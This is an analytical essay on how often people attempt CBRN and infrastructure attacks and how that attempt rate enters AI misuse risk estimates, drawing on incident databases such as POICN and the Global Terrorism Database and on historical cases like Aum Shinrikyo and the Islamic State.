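# How often people attempt catastrophic attacks, and what that implies for AI risk estimates

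## What an attempt rate is and where it enters a risk estimate

An attempt rate is the number of times a year that people in some population set out to commit a particular kind of attack. Criminologists use such rates for murder and bombing. People who estimate AI risk need one for the much rarer attempts to kill on a large scale with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or to cripple infrastructure such as a power grid by hacking its computers. AI companies test whether their systems could help with such attacks. A worrying result means that more people could do harm, and the expected harm then depends on how many of them would try.

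*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report from the research institute GovAI, illustrates how a risk estimate depends on the attempt rate. In its example, a trial finds that an AI system raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points. Righetti roughly estimates that 20 million people worldwide hold a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could pay for the equipment, so the trial implies that two million more people could make the virus. If one in a million of them would try to start an epidemic in any given year, the world gains two capable attackers a year. If one in a hundred million would, the same trial result implies one every fifty years.

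### The risk product

Most numerical estimates of misuse rest on a single multiplication. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common danger limits across AI companies, write it for each route of attack as:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm done by a success, in deaths or dollars. E[H] is the expected harm per year. If there are ten attempts a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people on average, the expected harm is 200 deaths a year. That figure is an average over many imagined years. In most of them nobody dies, and in roughly one out of five at least one attempt succeeds.

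Researchers can partly estimate P by watching novices work in a laboratory, and h by studying past epidemics or outages. But N depends on what people want, which laboratory trials don't measure. For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each factor in one attack scenario, in two rounds separated by a discussion. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many attackers there would be and how often they would strike, than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count has no upper limit. Even so, a tenfold error in N makes the estimate of expected harm wrong by a factor of ten.

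### From interest to attack

An attempt counts towards N when a person or group intending serious harm takes real steps towards an attack, whether or not it succeeds. It is hard to decide which steps count as real, because most people who think about such an attack stop at some point before carrying it out.

Peter Bergen's history of terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, published in 2026 in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, includes cases from most of these stages. Osama bin Laden showed interest before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he met a dismissed Pakistani nuclear scientist who showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb. Planning starts when someone settles on a weapon and a target and works out what to do. Acquisition means buying, stealing or making the material. People can fail at this stage or be caught during it, like the doctor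 whom Indian authorities arrested in 2025 with castor-bean mash suitable for making the poison ricin. Al-Qaeda in Iraq reached attempted use when it set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The blasts killed people, but the chlorine killed nobody, according to the CIA officer who led operations against the network. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with the nerve agent sarin. Whether that was a success again depends on how one defines success. Bergen counts it as evidence that even a rich group with trained scientists could not build a true weapon of mass destruction.

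An invented country shows how much the line matters. It has 50 million adults, and an all-seeing observer watches them for 20 years.

| Furthest stage counted | People who reached it in 20 years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 200 | 10 |
| Planning | 60 | 3 |
| Trying to acquire a weapon | 20 | 1 |
| Attempted use | 4 | 0.2 |
| Successful use | 1 | 0.05 |

The attempt rate and the chance of success must be measured from the same starting point. Suppose one analyst counts everyone who shows interest in an attack and reports ten attempts a year, while another counts only those who try to acquire something for one and reports one a year. If the chance of success is 1 in 200 for the first group and 1 in 20 for the second, both analysts arrive at one successful attack in twenty years. Combining the first analyst's rate with the second's chance of success gives one every two years,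 which is ten times too many, and the error can't be seen from the formula alone.

Sources draw the line for an attempt in different places. Righetti counts a person who puts in at least a month of effort within a year. A database of CBRN cases that Righetti uses starts at efforts to obtain a weapon and lists 581 of them, of which 263 succeeded. A survey of the twentieth century by the biological-weapons researcher Carus found 14 cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired one. Righetti treats this rate of more than half as an overestimate because successes are easier to observe than failures. That seems right, since interest that led nowhere mostly left no trace for Carus to find.

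An attempt rate also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents before it turned to sarin, so it appears once in a count of groups but many times in a count of efforts. Murray and colleagues remove this ambiguity by treating the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately.

### Two ways for AI to add attacks

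The usual word for what an AI system adds to a person's chance of success is uplift. Murray and colleagues call this "efficacy uplift", to separate it from "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks launched. (They also track whether attackers can go after bigger and better-defended victims, which belongs with harm per success.)

If people make ten attempts a year and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, we should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years on average. If AI triples the chance of success to 6 per cent and the number of attempts stays the same, the expected number rises to 0.6 a year. If AI instead doubles the attempts to twenty and the chance of success stays at 2 per cent, it rises to 0.4. If AI does both, it rises to 1.2, six times the starting level. Adding the two separate increases to the original 0.2 would give only 0.8, because it leaves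 out the effect of the higher chance of success on the ten extra attempts, which accounts for the other 0.4.

That last step assumes that the new attackers are as competent as the existing ones. If the ten extra people succeed only 2 per cent of the time even with AI, the total is 0.8 after all. So an estimate needs to account for who the additional attackers would be as well as how many.

The likely attackers are people who both want to carry out an attack and are able to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes this group as very small for biological weapons, because people with the motive rarely have the expertise and resources, and raises the possibility that widespread access to AI could enlarge it.

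Nobody knows the size of even the able group with much precision. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a series based on interviews with laboratory practitioners, Olvera reports two specialists' estimates of how many people in American academia could misuse a viral genome. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000. The other, who was stricter about skill and unsupervised laboratory access, estimated 40 to 70.

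Suppose that 10,000 people in a country of 250 million adults are able to carry out a catastrophic attack, and that one adult in a million is willing to. That makes 250 willing people. If willingness has nothing to do with ability, the expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.01, so there is about one chance in a hundred that the country contains any. If a million people were able, the expected number would be one.

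Willingness and ability may well be correlated, though, either positively or negatively. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that most individual attackers are disturbed people, and that the unskilled among them might have had the most to gain from AI. If the discipline needed to become a virologist also tends to weed out would-be killers, then fewer people are now both willing and able than a calculation that assumes independence gives, and wider access would increase their number by more than it gives. The case of Bruce Ivins suggests a positive correlation instead. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He was a biological-weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories, and his work gave him the means and perhaps the idea.

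Righetti adds that the two kinds of uplift might not be separate, because someone who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20 per cent chance. If would-be attackers reason this way, anything that raises P also raises N. If they never weigh the odds, or if a gun serves their purpose better, N does not change. N already includes an unskilled person who would have made a failed attempt with castor beans anyway, so AI changes only that person's odds of success, but N rises if AI leads someone to make an attempt who would otherwise have made none.

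### Base rates, reference classes and person-years

Analysts usually estimate N from how often people have tried before. A base rate is the frequency of an event in a reference class, which is the set of past cases that an analyst has chosen as comparable to the event in question. To compare groups of different sizes over different periods, analysts count in person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for one year. The invented country above, with 50 million adults over 20 years, accounts for a billion person-years. Its 20 efforts to acquire a weapon amount to 0.02 per million person-years. For comparison, the homicide rate in the United States is between 50 and 80 per million people a year.

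Because populations grow, person-years have to be added up year by year. A constant population of 20 million people produces 600 million person-years over 30 years, but a profession that grew steadily from 10 to 20 million in that time produces only 450 million. Someone also has to decide whose years to count. Suppose all 20 of the invented plotters came from among the country's two million science graduates. The rate for graduates is then 0.5 per million person-years, 25 times the rate for adults in general. If an AI system then gives everybody else a graduate's skill in the laboratory, whether the forecast should apply the graduates' rate to them depends on why graduates tried more often, which the count can't show. Their rate should spread with the skill if the skill was the reason, but not if the reason was something else about them, such as a grievance within the profession.

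The worst kinds of attack may have no direct precedents. Terrorists have never successfully used an infectious virus, so the base rate for such attacks is zero, but few analysts would accept zero as a forecast. Analysts instead use similar classes, such as people who sought any biological agent or people who committed some other rare and extreme kind of violence. The choice of class can greatly change the estimate. Righetti gets about 0.01 attempts per million person-years from CBRN cases and about 0.1 from a comparison with plots against American presidents.

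### A thin record and a thick one

Olvera counts a single fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Attempts are hard to count because few people make them, those who do have strong reasons to hide them, and those who give up don't report it. With so few events, one more or one fewer, or a different judgement about which cases count, can double or halve the rate.

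By contrast, the FBI received 859,532 cybercrime complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, according to figures cited by Anterola and colleagues. Money explains much of the difference. A thief who profits from one break-in has a reason to attempt another and can target many victims at once, whereas a person who releases a pathogen may act only once. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) names lower costs and the ability to run more operations as reasons criminals adopt an AI tool, beyond how well it scores on tests. Criminals who respond to costs in this way leave data that researchers can track from year to year.

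The cybercrime record is larger, but it also has gaps. Complaints are a count of victims, and one attacker may have thousands of victims. Many victims never complain. Anterola and colleagues compare the $16.6 billion in reported losses with an estimate of global cyber damage of around $500 billion a year, which is itself uncertain by a factor of several. Attacks that cripple infrastructure are also very different from bank theft, and there are few cases of them. Even so, the cyber record was enough better than the biological one that Anterola and colleagues worked through a calculation for cyberattacks, using values they describe as illustrative, but concluded that the evidence on biological attacks was too thin to support a threshold figure.

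### Four views of the number

Four positions on N recur in the literature. The first is that few people want mass-casualty weapons, because those who mean harm weigh costs and benefits and conclude that guns and bombs serve them better. The second is that more people would try if they could, and that many willing people are missing from the record because such attacks are difficult. The third is that comparison with other rare violence, used as a reference class, can give a rough but usable rate. The fourth is that the record is too thin to estimate a rate, even to within a factor of ten.

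In CTC Sentinel, Bergen describes decades of crude weapons and few deaths. He attributes this record to high barriers, which he fears AI and synthetic biology will lower, but the same record could also suggest that terrorists have little use for such weapons.

The four disagree about how many attempts police stopped, or plotters abandoned, without anyone recording them. They also disagree about whether an easier weapon creates attackers or mostly changes what existing attackers use, and whether the number of people who want mass harm is changing, which would make a long-run average misleading. A few attackers have now used chatbots, and their requests are a new kind of evidence. Cybercrime cases are plentiful, so researchers should be able to find out whether attacks multiply when they become cheaper.

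## What the incident databases count

Most estimates of how often people try to use CBRN weapons come from a few lists of past cases, which researchers compile from news reports, court papers and other public documents. Each list has its own rules about what counts as a case, and those rules can change the estimated attempt rate several-fold.

### Who keeps the lists

Most of the lists come from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Its Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers terrorism of every kind. *Identifying the global terror hubs and vulnerable motifs using complex network dynamics* (2018) puts its size at 170,350 events for 1970 to 2016. The database has no events for 1993 because that year's records went missing before START compiled it. Coders assign each event up to four weapon types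 from a list of 13, which *Modification of GTD from Flat File Format to OLAP for Data Mining* (2011) reproduces. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons each have their own code, so attacks involving them are easy to find.

The GTD's records up to 1997 come from staff at Pinkerton Global Intelligence Services, a private security firm, who logged attacks more or less as they happened. From 1998, researchers at START and a partner institute added attacks after the fact and refined the definition, so that an event had to meet at least five of six criteria. *A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure with application to global terrorism* (2020) recounts this history before searching the monthly counts for sudden shifts. A shift around 1998 could reflect a change in terrorism or just a change in record-keeping. Righetti points out that the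 GTD may also leave out plots that police foiled or plotters gave up, which is a more basic weakness for counting attempts.

START's researchers built a separate list of CBRN incidents because they thought most earlier datasets treated every source as equally reliable and did little to check that an event had happened. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the new dataset, Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Its coders grade the credibility of each source for a case and record their uncertainty about 98 of the main variables.

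POICN has since become the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists its three rules for including an event. The event must be deliberate. It must involve actual, planned or threatened violence, which can be against property alone. The person or group behind it must operate independently of any state, though they may accept materials or training from one. Plots therefore count even if nobody released anything. The database excludes purely criminal cases, although START keeps some where it also suspects an ideological motive.

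START has updated the database twice in recent years, and Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events up to June 2024. That is 76 more than POICN's 517, and at least six of the additions must date from 2017 or earlier, because no year after 2017 has more than ten events. Researchers went back as far as 2000 to look for cases that they had missed or that had only just come to light, so the counts for years long past can still grow.

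A companion list, the Actor Database, has one entry per person instead of one per event. It lists 541 identified people from 1932 to 2024, including criminals. While compiling it, START's staff repeatedly found poisonings and gas attacks with no ideological motive, some of which had hurt a lot of people. In Hawaii, for example, a criminal group released the irritant gas chloropicrin in nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. Four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 were also purely criminal, so they are not in the event database.

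START responded with a prototype Criminal CBRN Event Database of 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. That is up to seven a year from a first, limited search. There have been ten or fewer ideological events in every year since 2017, so a count that excludes criminal events appears to omit a large part of the recent record.

Seth Carus compiled the case histories in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* by himself. They cover crime as well as terrorism, but only with biological agents and only in the twentieth century. The 14 terrorist cases that Righetti cites come from this work. Carus also covers years before 1990, when START's event list begins. START's list therefore excludes the 1984 attack in Oregon in which members of a religious commune, the Rajneeshees, contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. By comparison, Tin and colleagues count 59 injuries from biological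 agents between 1990 and 2020.

| List | Period | Size | Plots without an attack | Purely criminal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | from 1970 | 170,350 events by 2016 | Many missing | No |
| POICN | 1990–2017 | 517 events | Yes | No |
| CBRN Event Database | 1990–June 2024 | 593 events | Yes | Only if ideology is suspected |
| CBRN Actor Database | 1932–2024 | 541 people | Yes | Yes |
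| Criminal CBRN Event Database | mostly 2014–2023 | 71 events | Yes | Nothing else |
| Carus's case histories | 1900–2000 | 14 terrorist cases of interest | Yes | Yes |

### Mostly chemicals, and few deaths

Tin and colleagues analysed 565 events from 1990 to 2020. Of these, 434 involved a chemical agent, 123 a biological one, 57 radiological material and 18 nuclear material. The figures add up to more than 565 because 60 events involved several agents. The database lists the agent only as an unknown poison or unknown chemical in more than a third of the chemical events.

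Many of these events are far from mass murder. Butyric acid, a foul-smelling liquid that activists have used against abortion clinics, accounts for 26 events, and sewage for four. Ricin is the most common biological agent, with 51 events, and together with botulinum toxin it accounts for just over half of the biological events. Both are toxins, poisons produced by living things, and unlike a virus they can't spread from one victim to the next.

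Tin and colleagues overstate the record when they conclude that their 565 events involved "the use" of CBRN weapons. Binder counts only 284 attacks or attempted attacks among the 593 events in the updated database. The rest were plots and other activity that stopped earlier. Of the 284 attacks and attempts, 83.5 per cent used a chemical agent and 28 used a biological one. Every biological attack in the database since 2011 has used a toxin.

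In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) break POICN down further. They were testing whether an AI system helped novices plan CBRN attacks, and they wanted a real-world benchmark for how often plots make progress. They kept only plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. This excluded cases where someone held an agent only as a threat, and what they call "protoplots", such as a laptop full of notes on pathogens with no other sign of a plan.

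| Weapon | Plots with intent to release | Agent used | 100 or more casualties | Other large cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) | – |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 | 4 with at least 10 casualties |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 | 1 with 50 casualties |

Casualties here seem to include the injured, since Tin and colleagues count 50 injuries and no deaths from radiological events.

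The share of plots that reach an attack also varies by ideology, probably because the weapons differ. All 22 anti-abortion events in Binder's count were attacks, compared with only two of the 22 right-wing events. Throwing a stink liquid into a clinic is much easier than making ricin, so these figures aren't evidence that the groups differ in competence.

The success rate also depends on the database. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970-2021* (Castro Delgado, Campillo-Palma and colleagues, 2025) found 353 chemical cases in the GTD, with a success rate of 78 per cent. In POICN, 55 per cent of chemical plots led to use. Success in the GTD differs slightly from use in POICN, but a higher rate in the GTD would be expected if POICN contains many failed plots and the GTD few. An analyst who took N from POICN and P from the GTD would overstate the number of successful attacks.

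Few events killed anyone. Binder could confirm deaths from the agent itself in 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23 per cent. (His report gives 31.3 per cent, which doesn't match his own counts.) In another 28, there was too little public information to tell. The confirmed deaths total 546 over 35 years, about 16 a year worldwide. Tin and colleagues give a higher total, 980 over a shorter period, because they include all deaths in an event, whatever the cause. Much of the difference probably comes from chlorine bombs like those of al-Qaeda in Iraq, where the blast caused the deaths. Tin and colleagues attribute only 19 deaths to events with biological agents.

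They also report 2.22 deaths per chemical "attack", but this is 965 deaths divided by all 434 chemical events, including plots in which nobody released anything. Binder's figures imply about 237 chemical attacks and attempts, and dividing by that number would give roughly four deaths each.

Records of ideological attackers omit the deadliest individuals. In the Actor Database, 12 people acting alone each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and START classes all 12 as criminals. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and he may well be Bruce Ivins, if START accepts the FBI's conclusion that Ivins sent the anthrax letters.

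### From 581 attempts to 13

Righetti's report shows how much the choice of filters affects the count. It cites 581 attempts in the event database to obtain a CBRN weapon, 130 of them biological. Elsewhere it cites 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, from the same database. Anyone who reads only the main text could take one of the biological figures for a mistake.

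The report's appendix explains the gap. Of the 130 biological attempts, 48 were by individuals. Righetti removes the other 82, which were by groups, small cells or unknown perpetrators, because the report is about lone attackers. Because the report is about epidemics, which toxins do not cause, he also removes the 35 individual cases that the database labels as toxins, leaving 13.

Righetti also filters the 13 cases by education, because he wants the attempt rate for people with science degrees. Education is unknown in about half of the cases. In the rest, at least half of the people had an undergraduate education. He assumes that the same proportion holds throughout, which gives 6.5 cases. He divides these by 630 million person-years (21 million graduates over 30 years) to get his CBRN-based rate of about 0.01 per million person-years. The count could range from about three, if none of the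 people with unknown education had a degree, to about ten, if all of them did. The missing education data therefore leave the rate uncertain by a factor of about three.

Dropping the toxins has a slightly larger effect, since including them would make the rate nearly four times as high. Whether to drop them depends on why people chose ricin, which the toxin label doesn't show. Someone who wanted to poison one particular person has little to do with epidemics, but an estimate of AI risk should include anyone who wanted to kill as many people as possible and settled for ricin because a virus was out of reach.

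Excluding groups makes sense for a model of lone attackers, but it removes Aum Shinrikyo, the clearest example of an organisation that tried to make biological weapons for mass killing. A risk estimate that also covers groups would have to restore the 82 other cases and re-examine them.

### Which actors turn to biology

Groups were behind most events in the full record. Binder attributes 64 per cent of events to formal organisations, 14 per cent to individuals and 8 per cent to small independent cells, with the rest unknown. Islamists account for 199 events and ethnic nationalists for 126.

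In Righetti's figures, individuals made 82 of the 581 attempts, and 48 of those 82 (59 per cent) were biological, compared with 16 per cent of attempts by everyone else. But 35 of the 48 involved toxins, so much of individuals' apparent preference for biological weapons is a preference for ricin and similar poisons.

Researchers have also tested such patterns statistically by merging POICN with data on ordinary terrorist attacks for 1990 to 2016. They ran logistic regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds that an actor pursued a biological weapon. The actor's type and ideology were the most important predictors. Pursuit was less common in countries with more ethnic divisions and tended to be less common in better-governed countries, though the strength of the link with governance varied with the measure of governance used.

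Most of the individuals in the merged data are American, so the researchers couldn't put a variable for North America and a variable for acting alone into the same model, and they had no good way to tell whether being American or acting alone explained these results. Binder suspects that Americans are over-represented because US courts publish more than courts elsewhere. Of the 541 people in the Actor Database whose location is known, about 35 per cent operated in the United States.

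Education would be the most useful characteristic for assessing AI risk, since it bears on whether a lack of skill keeps people from carrying out attacks. But the data on it are among the least complete. Of the 148 people whose education START could establish, 105 had at least some university education. The education of the other 393 is unknown. Reporters may well be more likely to mention a degree in chemistry than the lack of one, so the known cases may make attackers look better educated than they are.

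Even with complete data, the regressions would compare terrorists with other terrorists. They can help predict which people already set on violence will look into biological weapons. Estimating an attempt rate also requires knowing how many people in the general population get that far, which nobody can estimate from a dataset that contains only attackers.

### Trends, and the missing rate

The databases are most useful for showing broad changes over time. Binder finds that ideological CBRN events rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000. Three organisations produced the main surges in attacks: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. Another spike came in 1998, when China reported 22 events by a single group. Since 2021, every recorded attack has been in Russia or Ukraine.

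Castro Delgado and colleagues find a different long-run pattern in the GTD, with chemical attacks rising from 1970 to 2015 and then falling. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the GTD series starts 20 years earlier and its rise ends in the middle of Islamic State's campaign, which would lift the end of any trend line. Both show less frequent attacks in recent years, though the latest counts may rise because news of a case can take years to come out.

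The surges make it hard to turn event counts into a rate. Twenty-two events by one group represent only one or a few independent decisions to take up chemical weapons. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an insurgency, where armed groups control territory and are already at war. A rate that includes them is a poor guide to how often a lone person in a peaceful country would try. Excluding these attacks is reasonable, but it leaves a smaller and more uncertain number.

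The databases record almost no attempts to start a pandemic. HIV, with three events, is the only virus among the common biological agents that Tin and colleagues list, and no biological event in POICN reached 100 casualties. An analyst would most like to know how many of the people on these lists wanted to kill on the scale of a pandemic and would have used a contagious virus if they could have made one. The databases don't record this, so someone has to read the cases and judge.

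The researcher Rose Hadshar did this for organisations that pursued CBRN weapons between 1970 and 2024, and Righetti reports her results. She found one strong candidate, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Her best guess was the equivalent of about 2.5 real cases. The count over those 55 years ranges from one, if only Aum is accepted, to seven, if all seven candidates are.

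## The view that few people want mass-casualty weapons

Hadshar's best guess is about 2.5 organisations in 55 years. The simplest explanation for such a low number is that hardly anyone wants weapons of this kind. People with a grievance have had guns, explosives and vehicles all along, and these are enough for nearly everything attackers hope to achieve. If this is right, a lack of skill has little to do with why N is low for biological and nuclear attacks, and N would stay low even if an AI system supplied the skill.

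### Why attackers choose guns and bombs

The argument begins with what attackers want. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Byman and Subrahmanian, CSIS, 2026) lists publicity, legitimacy, intimidation, recruitment and polarisation as the aims of terrorist organisations. Many lone attackers want revenge. A shooting or a bombing can serve any of these aims, and none requires thousands of deaths.

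In an essay on her interviews with laboratory practitioners, Olvera calls biological weapons "bad weapons" and writes that "people who want to cause harm still follow a cost-benefit logic." An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects. Attackers who wanted to spare their own people would have to vaccinate them first, and a vaccination programme is hard to hide. In *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005), the political scientist John Mueller similarly warned that biological weapons used in combat may spread back to the attacker.

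Simple weapons have also killed more people. Bergen's history includes Omar Mateen, who shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 without any training from a terrorist group. Ivins was an expert and killed five, so an attacker who compared the two cases would have little reason to study microbiology.

Most terrorist groups are also conservative and stay with methods that are "tried and true", according to *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review of research on the subject. Mueller and Stewart (2018), in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, find remarkably little innovation in terrorists' weapons since 2001, except perhaps for the use of vehicles.

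If attackers don't want a weapon, making it easier to build changes little. Olvera adds that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so the methods attackers already prefer keep their advantage. Bergen cites interviews that fit this argument. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University spoke to 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not to work on weapons of mass destruction. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) likewise finds limited evidence that generative AI has significantly improved terrorists' capabilities.

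Perhaps the best evidence for a small N is how rarely people commit mass killings with ordinary weapons. Mueller and Stewart point out that a determined attacker can always find an unguarded crowd, however well governments protect airports and military bases. Yet Islamist extremists have killed only about six people a year in the United States since the attacks of 2001. Mueller and Stewart conclude that terrorism is rare outside war zones largely because hardly any terrorists live there. By Mueller's count, fewer than twenty terrorist attacks in the twentieth century killed more than 100 people. If many people wanted to cause mass death and lacked only more powerful weapons, there would presumably have been more large attacks with ordinary ones.

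AI might weaken Olvera's cost-benefit argument by reducing some of the obstacles it relies on. A virus would still be hard to aim, but expense, delay and the risk of failure all depend partly on skill. Suppose someone cares only about the number of deaths and must choose between a shooting that would kill ten people and a biological attack with a one in a thousand chance of killing 5,000. The shooting has the higher expected toll, at ten deaths compared with five. If AI raises the biological attack's chance of success to one in a hundred, its expected toll rises to 50, which is higher even if AI also doubles the shooting's toll to 20. The shooting may still be the better choice for someone who wants to frighten a city or avenge an insult. Olvera's argument therefore implies that people with limited aims will make few attempts at mass-casualty attacks, but that people who want as many deaths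 as possible will switch to them once the odds are good enough.

Olvera notes that the logic is well studied in military strategy. But armies have troops and territory to protect, while a lone attacker who expects to die may have nobody he wants to spare. Her interviewees' expertise on how hard it is to make a virus also doesn't qualify them to judge what killers want.

### What al-Qaeda chose

Al-Qaeda plainly wanted mass death. In 2001, its hijackers seized aircraft with box cutters and killed nearly 3,000 people. How much it wanted CBRN weapons is much less clear. Mueller's *Nuclear Bunkum*, in The American Conservative, cites the analyst Anne Stenersen's report that al-Qaeda budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on such weapons, according to files on a recovered computer. Aum Shinrikyo appears to have spent about $30 million on sarin, roughly ten thousand times as much. Some of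 bin Laden's associates wanted to pursue these weapons in the 1990s, but the same sources suggest he refused to fund the effort. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the apparent planner of the 2001 attacks, reportedly said the group's nuclear efforts never went beyond searching the internet.

Mueller also quotes a memo from an al-Qaeda laptop seized in Pakistan in 2004, which advised members to "make use of that which is available" and not to despair over what was out of reach. He interprets this as a preference for simple methods. But the memo describes the other weapons as unattainable rather than undesirable, so its author might have welcomed one that came within reach. Bergen adds that a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval in 2003 for using such weapons against American civilians. The physicist David Albright, whom Mueller cites as support, concluded that the invasion of Afghanistan had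 "nipped in the bud" whatever atomic work was under way. If the invasion cut the work short, its small scale is weaker evidence of what al-Qaeda would have done with more time.

Whether to count al-Qaeda's leadership in N therefore depends on whether a few thousand dollars of crude research is a real step. Its Iraqi branch clearly counts, because it used about 20 car bombs carrying chlorine between October 2006 and June 2007, according to *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018). So Mueller was wrong to write in *Nuclear Bunkum* that every terrorist attack since 2001 had used conventional methods.

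The Iraqi branch improved with practice. Its early bombs burned the chlorine instead of spreading it, but in March 2007 it carried out two or three large attacks in Fallujah and Ramadi, one of which exposed as many as 300 civilians. The campaign ended soon after these attacks, its most successful, which may mean the group had decided that ordinary car bombs served it just as well. But American forces also killed or captured many of the bombers, which could have ended the campaign even if the group wanted to continue.

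### What the Islamic State chose

The Islamic State is the hardest case for the view that few attackers want these weapons. It used chemical weapons at least 52 times in Syria and Iraq between 2014 and November 2016, according to an analysis reported by the New York Times and summarised in OODA Loop's *ISIS Used Chemical Arms at Least 52 Times in Syria and Iraq* (2016). It used chlorine and sulphur mustard, and made the mustard itself. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017) calls the group the first non-state group to develop a banned chemical warfare agent and fire it in projectiles.

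Binder and colleagues nevertheless think that the group put "scant organizational stock" in these weapons. It did not appear to improve its ways of delivering them, and its propaganda seems never to have mentioned them. They concede that only secret intelligence or a large body of internal documents could confirm their view. The lack of propaganda is weak evidence that the group was indifferent, since it may have had other reasons to keep quiet about a banned weapon.

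Chapman (2017), in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, offers better evidence that choice matters as well as ability. He compared the Islamic State with al-Nusra, a similar jihadist group. Both could carry out basic chemical attacks and had the same religious and retaliatory justifications for them, but their patterns of use differed. An analyst could not have predicted this difference from the groups' capabilities and justifications alone.

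Strack attributes the apparent end of the Islamic State's chemical weapons production to the loss of Mosul in June 2017, and reports that American intelligence believed the group had already set up a new chemical weapons cell elsewhere. This suggests that it had not simply lost interest. Among its supporters who attacked or planned to, the preference for simple weapons was strong but not universal. The attacks in the United States that Bergen describes involved guns and vehicles, including the truck that killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, but a supporter in Cologne tried to make ricin in 2018.

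### The forecasts that failed

Experts surveyed in late 2004 and early 2005 expected far worse. Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons and national security, and 85 replied. He asked them to estimate the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world, of a major biological or chemical terrorist attack with many deaths, and of a radiological "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city.

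| Type of attack | Within 5 years: median | Within 5 years: average | Within 10 years: median | Within 10 years: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) put the combined risk of some such attack "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70 per cent over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not derive those figures from the survey answers. Combining the four medians as if the risks were independent gives similar figures of 48 and 67 per cent. But Lugar warned that the risks were not independent. If the same conditions favour several kinds of attack, the combined chance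 is lower, which may be why he wrote "as high as".

Lugar also cautioned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it, and classed 105 of them as uncritical. They also noticed that about 12 per cent of the answers fell between 50 and 59 per cent, compared with roughly 4 per cent in each neighbouring band. Many respondents probably wrote 50 per cent, which people often do when they have no idea.

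None of the attacks in the survey has happened. (Booker and colleagues also write that nearly twenty years passed without any CBRN events, which is wrong because the chlorine and mustard attacks fell within that time.) How much this counts against the experts depends on the number they gave. An event with a 50 per cent chance of happening within five years has only a 6 per cent chance of not happening in four such periods in a row, so the combined estimate was probably far too high. At 15 per cent, close to the average answer for a nuclear attack, the chance of four periods without an attack is 52 per cent. As an illustration, Booker and colleagues updated the survey's average five-year estimate to account for the absence of nuclear attacks, and it fell only from 16.4 to 12.8 per cent.

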